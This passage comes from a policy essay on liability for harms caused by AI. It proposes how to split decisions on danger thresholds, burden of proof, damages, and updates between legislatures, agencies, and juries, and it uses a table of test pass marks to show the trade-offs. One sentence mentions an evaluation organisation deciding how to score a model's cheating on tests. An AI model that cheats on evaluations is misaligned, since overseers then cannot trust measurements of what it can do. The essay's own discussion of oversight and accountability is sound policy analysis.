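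| Thresholds | How much danger justifies special terms? | Which models are that dangerous? | Legislature for the level of danger, agency for the models |
| Proof | Is it worse to refuse a real victim or to charge the wrong developer? | Which logs can developers keep, and how reliable are they? | Legislature for the burden of proof, agency for the logs |
| Amount | Which losses count, and what is distress worth? | How much did N lose, and how much insurance can D buy? | Legislature for the rules, courts and accountants for N's loss |
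| Updating | Which changes need new public consent? | How fast are capabilities changing? | Agency, within limits that the legislature sets |

Every row contains both kinds of question, so no decision belongs entirely to experts or to the public. Proof, for example, involves a value judgment as well as technical questions, because presumptions like those in European law help more real victims but also lead to more wrongful payouts. Experts could estimate both effects, but a legislature should decide whether helping more victims justifies the extra wrongful payouts.

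Juries are well suited to deciding whether the defendant took reasonable care, because this depends on how badly the defendant behaved, and the mock jurors judged bad behaviour consistently. Juries still need experts to explain what the defendant could have done. Where there is no market price to guide the award, the legislature could give the jury a rating scale and set how ratings convert into dollars.

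To keep the rules current, the legislature could let an agency move the training threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and choose the tests for dangerous models. The agency could then respond within months when training becomes more efficient. It could not change the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe or abolish strict liability, because either change would alter what the public had agreed to.

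### Value choices inside technical thresholds

The main objection to this division is that experts cannot apply a technical threshold without making value choices of their own. Suppose a legislature makes developers strictly liable for any model that "can break into a well-defended network", and an agency tests each model 100 times. No model succeeds every time, so the agency has to choose a pass mark:

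| Break-ins needed for a model to count as dangerous | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 attempts | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 in 100 attempts | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The higher pass mark exempts six harmless models from strict liability, but it also exempts three dangerous ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which cannot be determined from the test results. METR faced a similar choice when it decided how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

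The objection is correct, but it doesn't follow that legislators should choose every pass mark. They would have to learn the details of each test, and do so again whenever the tests changed. A more practical response is to make the agency's value choices visible and reversible.

The agency could be required to explain its decision in public by publishing a table like the one above, stating which mistake it considered worse, and answering criticism from developers and victims' groups. American courts can already strike down a federal agency's decision if the agency does not explain it adequately. The agency should also describe the risk in more than one way, because people respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes. For example, "this pass mark catches three quarters of dangerous models" sounds better than "this pass mark misses one dangerous model in four". Some details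 would have to stay secret, since an account of how a model broke in could help criminals, but the agency could publish the number of successes without the methods.

A legislative veto would let elected representatives reject the agency's choice. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot do this alone, so a federal veto needs a vote of both chambers and ordinarily the president's signature. Congress could instead require that major changes be passed into law before they take effect, but then inaction would block them, even urgent ones. A reasonable compromise would require congressional approval to move a threshold outside the permitted range and let smaller changes take effect unless Congress passed a law against them.

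An expiry date would force the agency to justify its choice again. The date should apply to the pass mark, not to N's right to sue, or D could escape liability by delaying the renewal. If the agency missed the deadline, the statute could restore the legislature's default pass mark and let N prove in court that a model below it was dangerous.
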